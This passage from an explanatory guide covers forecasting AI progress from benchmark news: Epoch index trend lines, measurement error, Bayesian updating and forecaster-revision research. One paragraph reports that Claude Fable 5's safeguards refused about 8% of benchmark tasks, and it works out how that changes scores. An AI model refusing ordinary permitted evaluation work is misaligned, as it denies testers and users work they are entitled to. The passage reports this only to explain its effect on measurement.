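Epoch also publishes the score its trend line predicts for each week, with a 90% interval for the next record model. The prediction for 9 November was about 167.9, with an interval of about 164.4 to 173.9. Fable 5.2 scored about six points above the trend line, at the top of the interval. If progress had continued at the old rate, a score this high would have had about a 5% chance. The trend line doesn't reach 174 until mid-April 2027, so the model arrived about five months ahead of the trend.

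This estimate could be too high, because Epoch refits the whole index when it adds results, which can change old scores. Lee put Astra at 166 when it came out, but its November score was 169. The increase may come from new test results for Astra or from a general shift at the top of the scale. Epoch fitted the trend line to data from 1 September, so if the top of the scale has risen by three points since then, Fable 5.2 is only three points above the line and well inside the interval.

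The gap between two models in the same version of the index avoids that problem, but it also has a margin of error. Epoch's 90% interval for the earlier Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, or about three points either way. If the intervals for Fable 5.2 and Astra are equally wide and their errors are unrelated, the five-point gap is about 1.8 times its standard error. Fable 5.2 is probably better than Astra on these benchmarks, but the true gap could easily be two points or eight.

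The chance of a new trend depends partly on how likely a speed-up seemed before the score came out, so a score with a 5% chance under the old trend does not imply a 95% chance of a new one. Suppose a forecaster had given a 10% chance that progress had recently sped up, and thinks a speed-up would have given a score like Fable 5.2's a 30% chance. The likelihood ratio is 30/5, or 6, which raises the probability of a speed-up to 40%. The ratio should be smaller if part of the gain comes from the moving scale.

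Forecasters who compare every record with the trend line also need to allow for the number of comparisons. If the trend is unchanged and the deviations are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one of 12 records will land above the top of its interval. The following week, GPT-6.2 Astra, from a different company, roughly tied with Fable 5.2, which was better evidence than another look at the same score.

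Epoch noted that a five-point gain on its index roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. A rise of 14 points a year would then mean a doubling about every 130 days. METR estimated 131 days for models released since 2023, so the two measures seem to have moved together. The correspondence may not hold for the newest models, whose time horizons METR can't measure reliably.

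### Ask how the testers got the score

Epoch is an outside tester, but it also uses scores that companies publish. It acknowledges that developers may pick flattering results and that some train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. To limit selective reporting, Epoch runs its own tests and collects independent rankings, which include a model's results whether they are good or bad. Rerunning a benchmark does not correct for a model having been trained to do well on it.

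Even independent testers have to make choices that change the score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged some of their test questions. Testers could count each refusal as a failure or pass the question to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The testing company Artificial Analysis used the older model on about 8% of the tasks in its index.

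Suppose Fable 5 refuses 8% of a benchmark's tasks and solves 70% of the rest, while an older model takes over the refused tasks and solves half of them. The combined score is 68.4%. Counting the refusals as failures lowers it to 64.4%, and leaving those tasks out raises it to 70%. The 5.6-point difference between the highest and lowest scores is larger than many gaps between leading models. The combined score is the best guide to what customers with the same fallback will get, and the 70% comes closest to measuring Fable 5 itself.

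Readers can look for omissions by comparing a release post with earlier ones. Chan noticed that OpenAI's post for GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks in Anthropic's post for Claude 3, and suspected that GPT-4o did worse than Claude on the other four. But he thinks it would be wrong to ignore such posts, because a large lead on several benchmarks is good evidence that a model is better.

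Release posts and headlines also often leave out a model's cost and speed. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that the model led Artificial Analysis's index with a score of 65, but averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task and took more than four minutes to begin its answer. O'Shei thinks this suits jobs that can run overnight, such as checking software or searching legal documents, but not conversations or urgent work. These figures hardly affect a forecast of what AI can do, but they should lower a forecast of how many people will use that ability soon.

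Everyday users may not notice the record. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, writes that the model won't be appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends it for hard, long or complex tasks. This is one experienced user's opinion, but the index can't confirm or refute it, because it gives more weight to the benchmarks that best distinguish between models.

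The choice of tasks can also change which model ranks first. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis built the GDPx benchmark from 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering. They left out fields such as government and real estate, where they expect frontier models to matter less, so a forecaster interested in the whole economy should expect smaller effects than a GDPx score suggests. The rankings within each field are also much less certain than the overall ranking, because each field has only 19 tasks on average.

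### Write a question that can be settled

People who decide what counts as impressive after seeing a result tend to find it impressive. Lampa (2026), in *We need more science in the judgment of AI*, gives the example of computer games that a model writes from a single request. The internet is full of code for such games, so success is weak evidence of how the model will do with an unusual programming language. Lampa recommends fixing the hypothesis and the criteria before the test. Readers of AI news can do this by writing down a question, a deadline and the source they will use to answer the question.

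| Part of the story | Question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Will any model score at least 30 points more than GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 31 March 2027? | The index on that day |
| Ability | Will any model meet Epoch's standard for employees by 30 June 2027? | Epoch's published tests of its own staff's work |
| Effect | Will there be fewer financial analysts in the US in 2028 than in 2026? | Official employment statistics |

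The question about the result uses a gap from GPT-5, which Epoch currently fixes at 150, because the scale could change. A question about a score of 180 would be easier to read, but a change of scale could settle it without any progress. The number of analysts could fall for reasons unrelated to AI, so a "yes" to the question about the effect would support the story less strongly than a "no" would count against it, or at least against a rapid effect.

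Forecasts with a deadline also need to change when nothing happens. If an event has a 30% chance of happening within a year, and its chance of happening each month stays the same until it does, six months without it should lower the forecast to about 16%. Most changes will therefore be small reductions, with an occasional large increase when something does happen, so a forecaster who lowers an estimate every month isn't necessarily biased.

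### How much to change a forecast

The best evidence on how often and how far to change a forecast comes from geopolitics. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 volunteers who made predictions on 481 questions between 2011 and 2015 and could revise their probabilities until each question closed. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is 2(1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to the correct answer. A perfect forecast scores 0, a 50% forecast scores 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2.

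Atanasov and colleagues divided the forecasters by how often they changed their forecasts and by how much, then measured their accuracy on other questions. Calibration error in the table is the gap between the forecasters' probabilities and the actual frequencies, so lower is better. Discrimination is how well they separated events that happened from events that didn't, so higher is better.

| Typical changes | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
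|---|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

Forecasters who made small, frequent changes had the best results on every measure. "Frequent" is relative, since the average forecaster made only two forecasts per question, and the average change was 20 percentage points. Superforecasters made about five per question and changed them by 11 points on average.

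People who made small changes did well mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed less correction, not because smaller changes improve a forecast. People who revised frequently started no better than others but improved as they took in new information. When the researchers recalculated everyone's forecasts with changes 30% smaller, the final forecasts got up to 4% worse. Making the changes 20% to 30% larger improved the final forecasts by 0.3%.

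Training seems to help people find better starting points. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to a one-hour course on base rates, combining sources and updating. The training improved accuracy by roughly 8% to 10% in each season of the tournament. In Scientific American, the researchers report that the trained group also made smaller, more frequent changes to their forecasts, although the course didn't tell anyone to make small changes.

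These findings may not fully apply to AI. Atanasov and colleagues warn that they might not hold in areas such as sports or drug trials, where a single event often changes the odds sharply. Some AI news has the same effect. Someone who gave the Riemann hypothesis a 2% chance of being proved by 2030 should have raised that to almost 100% as soon as Lean's community certified the proof.

Nobody appears to have measured whether forecasts of advanced AI overreact to model launches, but a test used by Atanasov and colleagues could measure this. It compares how much forecasts move with how much they should move. If a forecaster's probabilities are sound, the squared changes on a question, including the final move to 0 or 1, should add up on average to p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast.

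Suppose a forecaster starts at 20%, jumps to 50% at each of two launches, falls back to 20% after each, and ends at 0 when the event doesn't happen. The squared changes add up to 0.40, while the expected total is 0.16. One question proves little, but a total that high across many questions would mean that the forecaster was overreacting. In the tournament, most forecasts moved too much by this test, and only the people who made small changes moved about the right amount. This seems to conflict with the finding that larger changes would have helped slightly, so the evidence on overreaction is mixed even in geopolitics.

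### Where the procedure can fail

The tournament offers an indirect reason to doubt the simplest alternative, which is to apply the same discount to every AI story. Shrinking every forecaster's changes by the same proportion made the forecasts worse. The best forecasters were much better at discrimination, which a uniform discount can't improve because it treats the proof of a theorem and a doubtful claim about crystals alike.

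A fixed discount also goes out of date. Suppose a forecaster gives every announced breakthrough a 10% chance of being real. If 10% of them are real, the forecaster's average Brier score is 0.18. If progress speeds up and 60% are real, the same forecast scores 0.98, almost twice as bad as answering 50% every time. The forecasters who underestimated AI's mathematical results would have needed to raise their base rates quickly.

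A forecaster using the likelihood-ratio method can mistakenly count the same evidence more than once. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 took first place on the Epoch index, and the Pakistani news site ProPakistani reported that it had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, 161 to 160. The story was accurate, but it was based on Epoch's own announcement, so anyone who had already read the announcement learned nothing new about either model from it. In Epoch's September data, the two models' 90% intervals overlapped almost entirely.

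Several stories based on the same press release should count as little more evidence than one. In the earlier example, one excited story raises the chance of a breakthrough from 5% to 11%. Counting five such stories as independent, each with a ratio of 2.4, would raise it to 80%, even if all five journalists had rewritten the same press release. If the four extra stories each have a ratio of only 1.1, because an editor might have dropped a weak claim, the probability is about 15%. A forecaster can trace each story back to its source and count the sources instead of the stories. An additional article is much stronger evidence if its reporter had someone rerun the test or found an expert who had read the proof.

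Trends can also change, and the change may be hard to see at first. Before reasoning models, the best score on the Epoch index rose by only 6 points a year. OpenAI released its first two reasoning models in September 2024, and the better one scored 136.6. This was four points above the earlier trend but within its 90% interval, which had an upper limit of about 137.7. In December, o1 scored 142.7, well above that month's upper limit of about 139. Epoch calculated these intervals later, with more data than anyone had at the time, so a forecaster in 2024 would have been even less certain.

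A forecaster who kept extending the old line would have expected a best score of about 146 in November 2026, but OpenAI's o3 passed that in April 2025. Extending the new line could instead overestimate progress, because a straight line through only 13 record models can't show whether progress is about to slow down.

Small assumptions about how the trend bends matter most for distant forecasts. A main researcher on the time-horizon study writes in the essay for METR that time horizons may eventually grow faster than exponentially. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing how strongly growth speeds up can move the arrival of AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050, so a forecast that gives only one date hides most of the uncertainty.

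One remedy is to forecast with several trends and give each a weight. The table does this for whether a model will lead GPT-5 by 30 points on 31 March 2027, a score of 180 on the current scale. The 40% weight for faster progress comes from the earlier calculation, but the other weights and the chances are rough judgements.

| What happens after Fable 5.2 | Weight | Best score expected on 31 March | Chance of 180 or more |
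|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 was an early jump, and the old line catches up with it | 30% | About 174 | 5% |
| The lead lasts, and scores keep rising by 14 points a year | 30% | About 179.5 | 45% |
| Scores now rise by about 20 points a year | 40% | About 182 | 65% |

The combined forecast is 0.3 × 5% + 0.3 × 45% + 0.4 × 65%, or 41%. The outcome should also change the weight on faster progress, from 40% to 63% if a model has reached 180 by the deadline, or to 24% if none has.
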